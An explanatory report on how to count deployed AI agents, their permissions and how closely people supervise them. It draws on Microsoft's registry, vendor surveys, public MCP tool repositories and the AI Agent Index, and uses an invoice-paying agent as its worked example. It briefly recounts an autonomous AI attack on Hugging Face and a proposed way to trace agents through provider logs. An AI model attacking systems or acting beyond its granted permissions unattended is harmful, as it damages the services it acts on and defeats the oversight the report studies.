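# Measuring how many AI agents are deployed, what they are permitted to do and how closely they are supervised

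## What would have to be counted, and who can see it

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act. It can run code, call an online service, edit a file or send a message, then look at the result and choose its next step. Companies use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers. At its Ignite 2026 conference, Microsoft said that Agent 365, its platform for managing agents, already held more than 50 million of them (Infobae, *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA*, 2026). A total like this doesn't show what the agents are permitted to do or whether anyone is watching them.

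Nobody can yet tell from public data how many agents hold persistent credentials, how many run for long periods without a person involved, or how many take consequential actions. Persistent credentials are keys, tokens or accounts that stay valid after the task they were issued for ends. Consequential actions change something outside the agent's own workspace and are hard or impossible to undo.

Without such numbers it is hard to learn much from accidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 2026. In 336 of them a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those involved real harm. The share with real harm was 8% for systems that wait for a person's approval and 54% for fully autonomous systems. These figures cannot show how much more dangerous autonomy makes an agent, because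 the records on systems that wait for approval are nearly all researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports, which rarely involve a victim, while many of the records on autonomous systems are failures and attacks in the field. It is also unknown how many agents of either kind were running. A hundred wrong payments in a year would be alarming if a thousand agents made payments, but much less so if ten million did. Kumar and colleagues also had to leave the agents' tool privileges out of their analysis, because too few of the public sources covered them.

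### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to read each invoice that arrives by email, compare it with the purchase order and pay the supplier. The wholesaler is the deployer, the organisation or person that puts an agent to work and gives it access to systems. The software company that sold it the agent is the product developer, which wrote the program around the model. The model runs on the machines of the model provider, which receives a request whenever the agent has to work out its next step.

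Each use of a tool is a tool call, so opening the invoice, looking up the order and instructing the bank are three tool calls. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard. A program that offers tools this way is an MCP server, and the wholesaler's accounting package might come with one. When a clerk types "pay this week's invoices", the agent works until it finishes or stops to ask something, and that stretch of work is a turn. All the turns and tool calls for the week's payments form a session. The software also writes telemetry, which is an automatic record of what it did and when.

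An agent's permissions have three layers, which are granted, effective and used. The granted permission is what the settings allow, such as the wholesaler's limit of €5,000 per invoice. The effective permission is what the agent is able to do. If its bank token works for any amount, the agent can pay more than the limit, perhaps without anybody at the firm noticing. The used permission is what the agent has done so far, and it may never have paid more than €3,200. If the token still works after the payments have gone out, it is a persistent credential.

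A payment's decision source is whatever allows it to go ahead, which may be a clerk's click, a stored rule for that supplier, an automated check, or nothing at all. Unattended time runs from the moment a person last gave the agent input or reviewed its work, for as long as the agent can still act. It can be far longer than a turn. An agent that finishes its work in four minutes on Friday is unattended all weekend if it starts again at every new email and still holds a live bank token. Rollback means restoring a system to its state before the agent's action. The wholesaler can roll back an entry in its ledger, but it may not be able to recover money that has reached a stranger's account.

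### Four things that "one agent" can mean

Counting AI agents requires deciding what qualifies as one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition and defines an agent as any AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), also requires the system to run in a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. If the wholesaler's software had the model read each invoice once and call the payment tool once, with no loop, it would count as an agent under Anthropic's definition but not under the Australian one, and there may be a great many systems that simple.

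Suppose we count the agents in the version with the loop on a busy Monday morning. The wholesaler has set up one product in two configurations. The first pays domestic suppliers by itself, and the second only drafts payments to foreign suppliers for a clerk to send. Forty copies are running, thirty in the first configuration and ten in the second, each with its own batch of invoices. Each copy has started three sub-agents, one to read the documents, one to match them to orders and one to fill in the payment forms.

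| Meaning of "one agent" | Count on Monday morning | Count on Monday night, with no work running |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 | 1 |
| Configuration | 2 | 2 |
| Running copy | 40 | 0 |
| Sub-agent | 120 | 0 |

All four usages are in circulation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents products, and a product gets one entry however many people run it. A product count doesn't show differences in scale, which can be enormous. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of people who build agents, received only 35 answers about the number of end users. In those answers, about 43% of the deployments had hundreds of users, and about 26% had between tens of thousands and over a million a day.

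Configurations matter because they largely determine how much an agent does alone. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system, not on which tools it has. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval of each action by default, but a user can also start it in a mode that skips the permission prompts. The wholesaler's agent moves money in one configuration and fills in forms in the other.

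Reid and colleagues use "agent" for the running copy. One specification can run as many instances, and each instance is an agent with its own context. In industry consultations in mid-2026, they found that coding products start worker agents, or sub-agents, for parts of a task, but that firms otherwise seldom connected agents on purpose. An invoice system of that period would more likely have passed each document through fixed stages, with one agent active at a time. The choice between counting copies and counting sub-agents therefore probably matters most in software work. Where sub-agents exist, a count of copies doesn't show whether the sub-agent that only reads invoices also holds the bank token. Reid and colleagues advise that a new instance should generally receive only a subset of its parent's permissions.

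Any failure rate depends on the unit counted. If the agent makes 2,000 payments that Monday and pays one supplier twice, the failure rate is one in one by product, one in two by configuration, one in 40 by running copy and one in 2,000 by payment. All four figures are correct, and a journalist could put any of them in a headline.

### What each party can see

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that nearly all its agents rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so counting could start with a few model providers, but they often see little of the system around the requests they receive. Anthropic says that it has no reliable way to link separate requests from its customers into sessions. It cannot tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders is ever executed, or whether a person later reviews the work of an agent that seems to run alone. In the wholesaler's case, the requests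 may well arrive under the product developer's account, leaving the provider unaware of the wholesaler. Where a firm runs an open model on its own machines, no outside provider receives any requests.

A product developer can see more, provided that its software sends usage data back. Anthropic is both provider and product developer for Claude Code, so it can follow a piece of work there from start to finish. In a later study, it analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people. The invoice agent's developer could see how long each turn lasted and when a clerk stepped in, but not the clerk's supervisor going through the bank statement on Friday afternoon. Only the deployer knows about that, and only the deployer can compare the permissions it meant to give with those it gave. However, each deployer sees only its own agents.

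The identity system is the software that issues accounts and credentials and checks them at sign-in. Microsoft says that in its version, Entra, an administrator creates a "blueprint", a template for many agent identities that also holds the credentials they use to sign in. Blueprints and identities roughly correspond to configurations and their copies, but an identity need not match a single copy. If the wholesaler ran all forty copies under one identity for each of its two configurations, Entra would list two agents.

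It is just as easy to overcount agents. Some systems accept only ordinary user accounts, so Microsoft lets an agent that needs them have a user account in addition to its agent identity, and one agent can then appear as two accounts. When someone deletes the agent, the user account remains, although it can no longer sign in. According to Microsoft, the audit logs by default record an agent identity's actions as those of a service principal, the kind of account that ordinary software has, and record actions taken through the agent's user account as those of a user. An administrator has to look up the identifiers to find out which "users" are agents.

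Finally, the service the agent acts on, here the bank, has the best evidence of the effect, because the money moved, but almost no evidence of the cause. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, call this an "observability gap". The party that meets the agent sees what it does but not the model account behind it, while the provider sees the account but not the outside events, so neither can connect the two alone. Their example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations, but the source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations were connected. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive signal in something the agent will read and having the provider search its logs for that signal.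 This could trace one agent after an incident, but it would not produce a count.

Set against the three questions, the five positions look roughly like this:

| Party | Persistent credentials | Time without a person | Consequential actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The key to the model; others only if they turn up in a request | Gaps between human messages, where it can link requests | The tool call and any result sent back, real or simulated |
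| Product developer | Those that its product stores | Time since the last input in the product | The tool call as its software carried it out |
| Deployer | Those it issued, if it kept a list | Input and review, including review elsewhere | Changes in its own systems |
| Identity system | Those it issued, and their use at sign-in | Nothing | Access to a service, but not what followed |
| Service acted upon | The one that the agent presented | Nothing | The effect |

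No row is complete. The deployer's row comes closest, but every firm or person using agents is a deployer, so a national figure would need records from many of them.

### Capability and deployment

Much of what the public knows about agents comes from tests of capability, which measure what an agent could do under set conditions. Deployment is what somebody allows an agent to do in real work, and what it then does. A laboratory might show that a model can handle a month of invoices without help, but a wholesaler using that model may still let it only draft payments.

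METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compares this with Claude Code, where only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than roughly 42 minutes and the median turn was much shorter. Anthropic takes the comparison, together with data on its own staff's use, as a sign that people give models less latitude than the models can handle. That may well be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, and the company says the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's five hours is the time a person would need for the task. The 42 minutes is how long the software ran before it stopped, and a fast model can finish a long human task in a much shorter turn. METR's test also had no user who could interrupt the model and no real consequences.

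Counting tools can mislead in a similar way, because a payment tool can exist, or be downloaded, without any agent using it to make a payment. An agent's "action space", Stein's term for the set of actions its tools make possible, is still a good guide to the harm it could do.

Deployment can also change much faster than capability. According to Microsoft, an Entra administrator can grant certain permissions once, to a blueprint, and every agent identity in the organisation created from that blueprint receives them automatically. If the wholesaler's drafting configuration gained the right to send payments this way, ten more copies could start sending them the same morning, even though the model and its test scores had not changed.

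## Counting agents from Microsoft's registry and from company surveys

Microsoft (2026) announced on 17 November that organisations had registered 50 million agents in Agent 365 since the platform's launch in May. This count seems a natural place to start because it comes from records rather than people's recollection. How much we can learn from it depends on how agents get into the registry and what counts as one entry.

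### How an agent enters the registry

The registry is a list of an organisation's agents that its administrators can search and manage. According to Microsoft, it automatically includes agents that people build with the company's own tools (Foundry, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder). If the wholesaler had made its invoice agent in Copilot Studio, the agent would be in the registry without anyone at the firm registering it.

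Agents on other companies' platforms take a little more work. Microsoft documents a preview version of registry sync for Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie. An administrator chooses a platform and region, enters a key and presses a button, and the software copies in the agents it finds there. If a firm has written its own agent, a developer can add Microsoft's software kit to the program.

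*What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) lists the contents of a registry entry as the agent's name, publisher, platform and owner, who can use it, which data and tools it can reach, and some information on its use. A footnote adds that the fields vary with the platform and with how the agent was built and registered, so some entries hold only part of this. Semperis' *The Agent Registry* explains that the registry also includes "registry-only" agents, which have no Microsoft identity of their own.

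### Registered agents that are idle, duplicated or missing

In its guide to the administrators' overview page, Microsoft defines the registry figure as the total of all agents available in an organisation's catalogue, so an agent that an employee built for a demonstration and never opened again would still count. Microsoft has this problem with its own hundreds of thousands of in-house agents. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) describes how the registry helps Microsoft's administrators find agents that have no owner, are unused or duplicate others. The company's IT organisation is still checking that inventory and settling discrepancies with the product teams.

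The catalogue also includes agents that Microsoft supplies. If the 50 million is the sum of every organisation's catalogue, ten Microsoft agents available in 100,000 organisations would add a million entries, even if those organisations had built none of their own. The wording "since its May 2026 launch" also allows for the total to include agents that people have since deleted.

Microsoft measures activity separately. The overview page shows active users, sessions and running time for the past 30 days, but according to the guide, these measures cover only certain types of agent, including SharePoint agents and those connected through Microsoft's software for recording activity. A map of all the agents supports usage data only for organisations with fewer than 4,000 agents, according to Microsoft. The guide defines "exception rate" as the percentage of sessions that finished without errors,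 which is the opposite of what most readers would expect.

None of these measures shows how long agents run unattended. Microsoft calculates running time by adding up the length of every session, so forty one-hour sessions of the invoice agent would count as forty hours whether or not a clerk was watching. The fields that Pozin and Baroudi list don't include the time of the last human input or review.

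One entry in the inventory may stand for more than one agent, and some entries may be ordinary apps. Administrators can download the inventory through a programming interface, which lists what Microsoft calls "packages". Rencore's *Agent*, a documentation page from a company that sells administration software, explains that a package can contain several elements, such as an agent, a bot or an Office add-in.

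The registry may also list the same agent twice. Suppose the wholesaler's agent runs on Amazon Bedrock and a developer has registered it through Microsoft's kit. An administrator who doesn't know this then syncs the firm's Bedrock account. Microsoft's instructions for the sync include no step for matching imported agents against existing entries, so the agent might well get a second entry.

Adding up several vendors' totals would make the double counting worse. Salesforce also sells a registry, Agent Fabric, which automatically discovers agents on Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, according to Law (2026), in *Salesforce*. Microsoft's registry imports agents from Bedrock, Vertex AI and Salesforce. A single Bedrock agent could therefore appear in Amazon's records and in both registries.

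Even Microsoft's own products don't provide a single total. Orchestry's *From four admin portals to one Microsoft 365 agent inventory* (2026), a post by another software vendor, compares four places where an administrator might look for agents. No two of the counts agree, although each is correct for what it covers. One counts agents that someone has published to a channel, another includes unfinished drafts, and a third covers agents in Teams. The fourth is SharePoint, where agents are files that an administrator has to search for site by site.

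Some agents never appear in the registry. Those that run on an employee's own computer can read files and execute code without going through any company-managed cloud service. Pozin and Baroudi say that at launch Agent 365 could detect only one such program, OpenClaw, and only on Windows machines, with Claude Code and GitHub's command-line agent to follow. In November, Microsoft announced more tools for finding local agents. Some agents that use Microsoft's own identity system can also be missing. Microsoft warns that identity blueprints administrators created earlier may not appear until somebody registers them.

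The 50 million figure overcounts working agents by including idle entries and duplicates, and undercounts them by leaving out undiscovered agents. Nobody outside Microsoft can say how large either error is, so the figure can't be used even as a minimum or a maximum.

### Firms with at least one active agent

An earlier Microsoft figure has a much clearer definition. In its Cyber Pulse report of February 2026, the company found that more than 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had active agents. Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) explains that the company used its own telemetry from the last 28 days of November 2025 and included only agents built with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, two tools that require little or no programming. An agent counted as active if it was in production and had interacted with a user or run on its own at least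 once in those 28 days.

This is a count of firms, so a company where one employee asked an agent one question in November counts as much as a company with 100,000 busy agents. Eighty per cent of 500 is 400, so the finding would be true whether the whole Fortune 500 had about 400 active agents or 40 million. Firms that used only other vendors' agents don't count towards the 80 per cent, so the share of firms with any kind of agent may be higher.

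A count of agents that passed this activity test would be more useful than either of Microsoft's published figures because it would exclude abandoned demonstrations. It would still include agents that ran only once in four weeks, and it would not separate agents that answer questions from agents that act alone.

Cyber Pulse also reports that 29% of employees have used agents for work without the IT department's approval. This figure is weaker because it comes from a survey of 1,725 data security leaders in July and August 2025, not of employees in general. The leaders were presumably estimating what their staff do, and unapproved agents are the ones they are least likely to know about.

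### From 750 answers to seven million agents

Surveys can in principle count agents that no registry lists. The best-known totals come from Gravitee, a company that sells software for managing agents. In early 2026 its chief executive, Rory Blundell, said that more than three million AI agents were operating within corporations, a larger workforce than Walmart's. An article on longform.social gives enough detail to recalculate that figure.

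The polling company Opinion Matters surveyed 750 IT executives and practitioners in December 2025. On average, their businesses had 36.9 agents deployed. Gravitee then took government estimates of the number of businesses with at least 250 employees, which were 8,250 in the UK and 77,000 in the US, and multiplied:

(8,250 + 77,000) × 36.9 = 3,145,725

If each respondent answered for a different business, respondents reported about 27,700 agents in all, and the published total is roughly 114 times that. Scaling up is not wrong in itself, since all surveys do it, but the total is only as reliable as the 36.9 figure, which there are several reasons to doubt.

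One problem with company surveys is that respondents may not know how many agents their company has. Microsoft's Cyber Pulse report lists "How many agents are running across the enterprise?" among the basic questions that many organisations struggle to answer. Vendors argue that companies should buy a registry because executives don't know how many agents they have, so it is odd to rely on executives for the count.

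The average also depends on what respondents counted as an agent. Someone at the wholesaler could truthfully have given any answer from one to 120, so unless the questionnaire defined "agent", the average combines counts of different things. Also, if the average left out businesses with no agents, multiplying it by all 85,250 businesses gives too high a total.

In June, Gravitee more than doubled its estimate in *New data shows 7 million AI agents already at large* (2026), which also announced Gamma, the company's new product for managing agents. Mitchell (2026), in *Gravitee launches Gamma as UK AI agents top 713,130*, reported that 713,130 of the agents were British. That figure is exactly 8,250 times 86.44, so it is almost certainly another average multiplied by the same number of businesses, rather than a count.

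The increase may be partly real, since firms did add agents in 2026, but the respondents also seem to have changed. The December survey covered IT executives and practitioners, while Mitchell says the later one covered 750 chief technology officers and vice presidents of engineering at major enterprises. If the later respondents worked at larger companies or defined agents more broadly, the average would have risen even if no company had added agents.

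Two other vendors have published averages. According to Law, Salesforce's 2026 Connectivity Benchmark Report, which it produced with the research firm Vanson Bourne and with Deloitte Digital, puts the average at 12 agents per organisation. Jitterbit, which sells automation software, reports 28. We can put all of these through Gravitee's multiplication to see how much depends on the average:

| Vendor's survey | Average agents per organisation | Total for the same 85,250 businesses |
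|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 12 | 1.0 million |
| Jitterbit | 28 | 2.4 million |
| Gravitee, December 2025 | 36.9 | 3.1 million |
| Gravitee, announced June 2026 | over 82 | over 7 million |

Salesforce and Jitterbit did not make these projections, and their surveys may have covered different kinds of organisation. All four averages come from three vendors, each of which sells something that a firm with many agents might need. That doesn't make the numbers false, but a range from one million to seven million is too wide to be of much use. Some of that spread probably comes from differences in who was asked and what they counted as an agent.

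### When one firm has most of the agents

Averages can also mislead even when every answer is correct. Suppose 99 firms have five agents each and one has 5,000. The mean is about 55 agents per firm, but the median is five and no firm has close to 55.

If a survey misses the large firm, every firm in its sample will have five agents. Its estimate for all 100 firms will be 500, about an eleventh of the true total. A random sample of ten firms has a one in ten chance of including the large firm. If it does, the sample mean is 504.5 and the estimated total is 50,450, about nine times too high. Over a great many surveys these errors would cancel out and the average estimate would be the true total of 5,495, but any single survey of ten firms gives either 500 or 50,450.

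Companies do differ this much. Law reports that Alcon, an eye-care company, built more than 900 agents in under a year, which is 75 times Salesforce's average. Microsoft put its own number at more than 100,000, and later reports put it in the hundreds of thousands. If one of Gravitee's 750 respondents in December had come from a firm with 100,000 agents, the mean would have risen from 36.9 to about 170, and the published total from 3.1 million to about 14.5 million. But a careful pollster might have mistaken that answer for a typing error and deleted it.

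Claims about unsupervised agents are similarly uneven. Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) states that half of the agents in manufacturing and telecommunications run "entirely unmonitored". In *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log*, the pseudonymous blogger t49qnsx7qt-kpanks words the finding of the company's security report differently, saying that on average 47.1% of an organisation's agents were "actively monitored or secured". The blogger treats the other 52.9% as agents that keep no log. The blog is weak evidence for the report's exact wording, but if the quotation is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent that nobody watches can still keep a full log from which somebody could reconstruct what it did.

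The 47.1% of agents that are monitored is described as an average across organisations, which can be very different from the share of all agents that are monitored. Multiplying the remaining 52.9% by three million, which gives about 1.6 million, is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the number of unmonitored agents. In the invented example, suppose that the large firm monitors all of its 5,000 agents and the other 99 firms monitor none. The average firm then monitors 1% of its agents, although 91% of all the agents are monitored. If instead the large firm monitored none of its agents and the other 99 firms monitored all of theirs, the average firm would monitor 99% of its agents, but only 9% of all the agents would be monitored.

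"Unmonitored" is also different from unattended. The wholesaler's clerk might read every payment the agent drafts before sending it, even though the IT department has no security software connected to the agent. IT executives answering a survey would probably report that agent as unmonitored. Another agent might pay invoices all weekend with nobody watching, while security software records every tool call.

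### Asking the people who build agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* instead asked developers about particular systems. Between April and November 2025 it interviewed 20 teams, 14 with a system in production and six with a pilot. Recruitment began with teams at large technology companies in the researchers' professional network and widened from there. It also ran a 47-question online survey, distributed through conferences, courses and social networks, which received 306 valid responses. The main results cover the 86 responses about systems that were explicitly in production or a pilot. All the questions were optional, so many results rest on fewer than 86 answers.

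Most of the deployed systems (68%) carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% carried out fewer than five. These are the findings most relevant to supervision. Sixty respondents answered the question, so the 68% represents about 41 systems. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been around 12 percentage points either way. The interviews were consistent with these results, since developers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance in 16 of the 20 cases, and only one team let its agent explore freely, inside a sandbox (an isolated test environment).

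Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluated their system, 74% relied on human review. Some of the interviewed teams had an expert approve the actions their agent suggested, and one gave its agent read-only access, so it could report faults but not repair them. About 52% of the systems served a company's own employees. The teams considered this safer because mistakes mattered less and help was close by.

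This is better evidence about supervision than the vendor surveys, because developers know how many steps their agents take, while executives are guessing at a total. But ten steps can take seconds or hours, and one of them can be a bank transfer. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had systems that could work in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches, so a low number of steps doesn't mean someone was watching. The answers also predate Microsoft's figure of 50 million by a year or more, and models have since become able to work alone for much longer.

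These results cannot be scaled up to a country, because nobody knows how many deployed systems the 86 were drawn from. The researchers also acknowledge that their sample probably over-represents their own professional networks, and they present the study as a record of leading practice, not a survey of all agents.

The US Census Bureau, by contrast, can draw a proper sample of the country's businesses. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey regularly asks them whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The yes-or-no answers work well for tracking the spread of AI among firms, but they don't distinguish a business that uses a chatbot to edit its emails from one with 5,000 agents making payments.

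## What public tool repositories and product documentation show

Microsoft's registry and the vendors' surveys try to count agents directly. Stein, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counted agents' tools instead. Developers publish many tools openly, so counting them doesn't require any company's cooperation. The study covers 177,436 tools on MCP servers created between November 2024, when Anthropic released the protocol, and February 2026.

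### How Stein collected and sorted the tools

Stein searched GitHub, a site where developers publish code, for projects with the phrase "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or README (the page that explains what the software does). A project also needed at least one star, roughly a user's bookmark. Stein added projects from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and from two popular lists, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove projects that were not MCP servers, and kept only the servers that clearly described their tools, leaving 19,388.

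The list of tools comes from what developers wrote about their software, so it may include some that don't work. Stein read each server's description only once, on 1 October 2025 for servers created before that month and on 1 February 2026 for newer ones. If a developer created a server in January 2025 and gave it ten more tools in August, all ten count as January tools. The measured growth, from about 4,900 tools in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026, may therefore be too low. But the early months leave out any servers that developers had deleted before Stein collected the data, which would make the growth look faster than it was.

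Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something in the outside world. The wholesaler's agent uses a perception tool to open an invoice, a reasoning tool to compare it with the order and an action tool to instruct the bank. Stein checked the sorting by asking people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning to label samples without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 81% of the tools.

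The "action" category is very broad and includes editing a file, running code, logging in, making a phone call and moving a robotic arm. An agent that edits a draft in its own folder has used an action tool, but the edit isn't consequential because anyone can undo it. Stein suggests that future studies could separate actions by how reversible they are.

### Rating the stakes by occupation

Stein used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, to estimate what was at stake. The model matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks by choosing first among 12 broad fields, then among narrower groups within the field, and finally among the tasks in that group. Each task belongs to an occupation, which has a score from 0 to 100 based on O\*NET's survey of workers about how their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's image, reputation or finances. Stein treats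 scores under 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high.

This rates the job rather than the tool. A tool that looks up exchange rates for financial managers would get a high rating although it can't spend anything, while one that deletes databases for systems administrators would get a medium rating although its effects may be permanent. Stein gives a real example from medicine, where the published tools help to process images but don't authorise prescriptions. The matching is also less reliable for single tasks, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed less than 70% of the time.

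Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations. Finance was an exception, because its high-stakes occupations had more action tools than the overall pattern predicts. But that pattern is a curve that explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so many occupations will be far above or below it. Stein's separate count of payment tools is better evidence that agents are getting access to money.

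### What the download figures measure

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the published tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service accounted for 18% of the tools but only 5% of downloads. Stein estimated from downloads that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of tools in use over the 16 months. (Stein's summary on the AISI website gives 24% as the starting point.) Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes the increase mainly to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

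Only 36% of the published tools were action tools, so the 65% depends heavily on which servers people downloaded. Stein had monthly download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, which were available from NPM and PyPI, the standard public sources of JavaScript and Python packages. Thirteen servers accounted for 79% of the NPM downloads, and Stein acknowledges that misclassifying a few popular servers could affect the results.

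The result also depends on how developers divide their servers into tools. People download whole servers, not single tools, so Stein assumed that each download meant one use of every tool on the server. Suppose developers download two servers 1,000 times each. One controls a browser and has 16 action tools and four perception tools, while the other has a single perception tool for searching a company's accounts. The calculation gives 16,000 uses of action tools out of 21,000, or 76%, although half of the downloads were of a server that can only read. If the second server's developer split its search tool into 20 smaller ones, the share would fall to 40% without any change in what people downloaded or what their agents could do.

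The shift towards action is probably real, since it is large and also appears among company-published servers. But "65% of use" doesn't mean that 65% of agents' tool calls were actions. Measuring that share requires records of the calls, such as Anthropic's sample of about a million.

### From downloads to deployed agents

Suppose the wholesaler installs a public payment server once, on one machine. That installation adds one download to the statistics, even if the forty running copies of the wholesaler's agent use it to make 2,000 payments on Monday and thousands more over the following months. A software company that sets up a clean machine for every automated test of its code might download the same server 500 times in a week without making any payments.

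Changes in how developers work can therefore raise the number of downloads even if no more agents are in use. Monthly downloads in the study rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Stein gives the example of a developer who downloads a server when adding it to a coding agent on a new virtual machine, a temporary computer simulated in software. If developers moved their coding agents from laptops to virtual machines that start afresh for each task, downloads would multiply even if the agents did the same work.

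Repeated downloading probably did not inflate all servers' numbers equally, so the shares may be wrong. Developers commonly use Playwright, one of the tools behind the rise in action, to test websites automatically, so repeated downloads may well have inflated its numbers more than those of a server that searches scientific papers.

Many agents also use tools that don't appear in the download figures. The wholesaler may have written its own unpublished connection to the bank, or it may use a server hosted by another company or a connector built into its chat product. Stein compared the downloads with Smithery's own usage counts for January to August 2025, which include some remotely hosted servers. IT tools made up about 80% of use there, compared with 90% of downloads, which suggests that the downloads give too much weight to developers. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which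 tools developers are trying out, rather than which ones firms use in routine work.

About half the downloads of action tools from PyPI came from internet addresses in the United States. A British firm that runs its agent on a rented American server would count as American, so these data can't give a reliable figure for each country.

Even the number of published tools is becoming harder to interpret. The share of new servers that showed signs of help from an AI coding agent rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Because these agents make servers much easier to publish, thousands of new ones may appear that few people need.

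Researchers can measure deployment more directly by examining the computers on which agents run. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company machines, explains that configuration files can reveal an agent even when it isn't running. A file that lists a payment server is better evidence than a download, because somebody has connected the server to an agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent has paid anyone. The detector in the study reads only files in the user's profile, so it misses servers that developers set up for a single project.

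*Detecting Shadow AI*, published in November 2026, still cites Stein's figures, which end in February. These tools spread so quickly that the figures may already be well out of date. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, published in July 2026, calls the way developers integrate MCP servers in practice "under-studied".

### The trial with the UK's financial authorities

Stein's work on payments was part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities. AISI developed the monitoring with the Bank of England, which wants early warning of changes that could threaten the financial system. In *Financial Stability in Focus*, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had already planned to follow AI through a regular survey of firms, a consortium and information from supervisors. Public tools can give an earlier signal. For example, developers published a server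 for a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet on GitHub in January 2025, and an official version followed in April. According to Stein, surveys of regulated companies might take months or years to detect such a change.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each server's description and gave it one of five payment levels:

| Level | What the server allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to do with payments |
| 1 | Reading invoices, balances or payment history |
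| 2 | Creating a payment request or link, without paying |
| 3 | Paying through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Paying directly, for example by transferring cryptocurrency |

Stein reports that the number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency transfers are especially worrying because they are often hard to reverse and receive less regulatory oversight. It isn't entirely clear how many of the 1,578 servers can make payments, because the caption to Stein's chart describes them as having "any tools for payments", which might include some that only read invoices or create payment links. Six human checkers agreed with the model's classification 83% of the time.

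Stein calls these "autonomy levels", but they don't show whether a person approves the payments. The wholesaler could connect its agent to a level 4 server and still require a clerk to confirm every transfer, or connect it to a level 3 server and let it pay through Stripe all weekend without approval. The approval setting is in the wholesaler's software, so readers can't determine it from the server's public description.

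The count can also miss agents that pay without a payment tool. If the wholesaler gives its agent a browser and the password to its bank's website, the agent can make transfers there, but only the browser appears in the statistics. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads during the study. If this continues, Stein expects tool counts to reveal less and less about particular industries. One suggestion is to monitor published "skills", sets of instructions that tell an agent how to combine its tools for a particular kind of work.

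On 1 April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms had yet to deploy agentic tools in ways that pose risks to the financial system as a whole (Insurance Journal, 2026). This is compatible with the count of 1,578 payment servers, since hobbyists and start-ups may have published many of them and large banks could be using none. In June, Bank deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that it probably won't be practical to have a person involved in everything an agent does (Seers, 2026). The authorities will therefore need to ask firms or payment companies which payments a person approves, and the tool count can help them decide whom to ask.

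### Thirty products in the AI Agent Index

Product documentation can show some of the controls that a list of tools leaves out. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, seven researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each of 30 products, using public documents and correspondence with developers. They chose the products from 95 candidates. Each had to be general-purpose, available to anyone and able to make at least three tool calls without help. It also had to meet a threshold for importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The researchers tried some of the interfaces but didn't test how the agents behaved.

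The wholesaler's invoice agent would not qualify because it does one job for one firm. If the wholesaler had built it in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the Index would cover it only through the Copilot Studio entry, which also covers every other agent customers have built there.

The researchers rated autonomy on a scale from level 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only observes. Chat assistants were mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business platforms were at levels 1 and 2 during agent design, but the finished agents often ran at levels 3 to 5.

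For platforms where customers build agents, the ratings describe the most capable version a customer could readily set up. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires a person's approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. Its level 5 rating means that unsupervised work is possible, but does not measure how often customers let agents work this way. Such ratings therefore cannot be combined with the count of 50 million agents in Microsoft's registry to estimate how many work unsupervised.

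The Index is more informative about what developers disclose. Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23. Those products may still have been tested. The researchers wrote "none found" where they could find no public information and "none" only where they had confirmed that something didn't exist. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and only four sent substantive comments.

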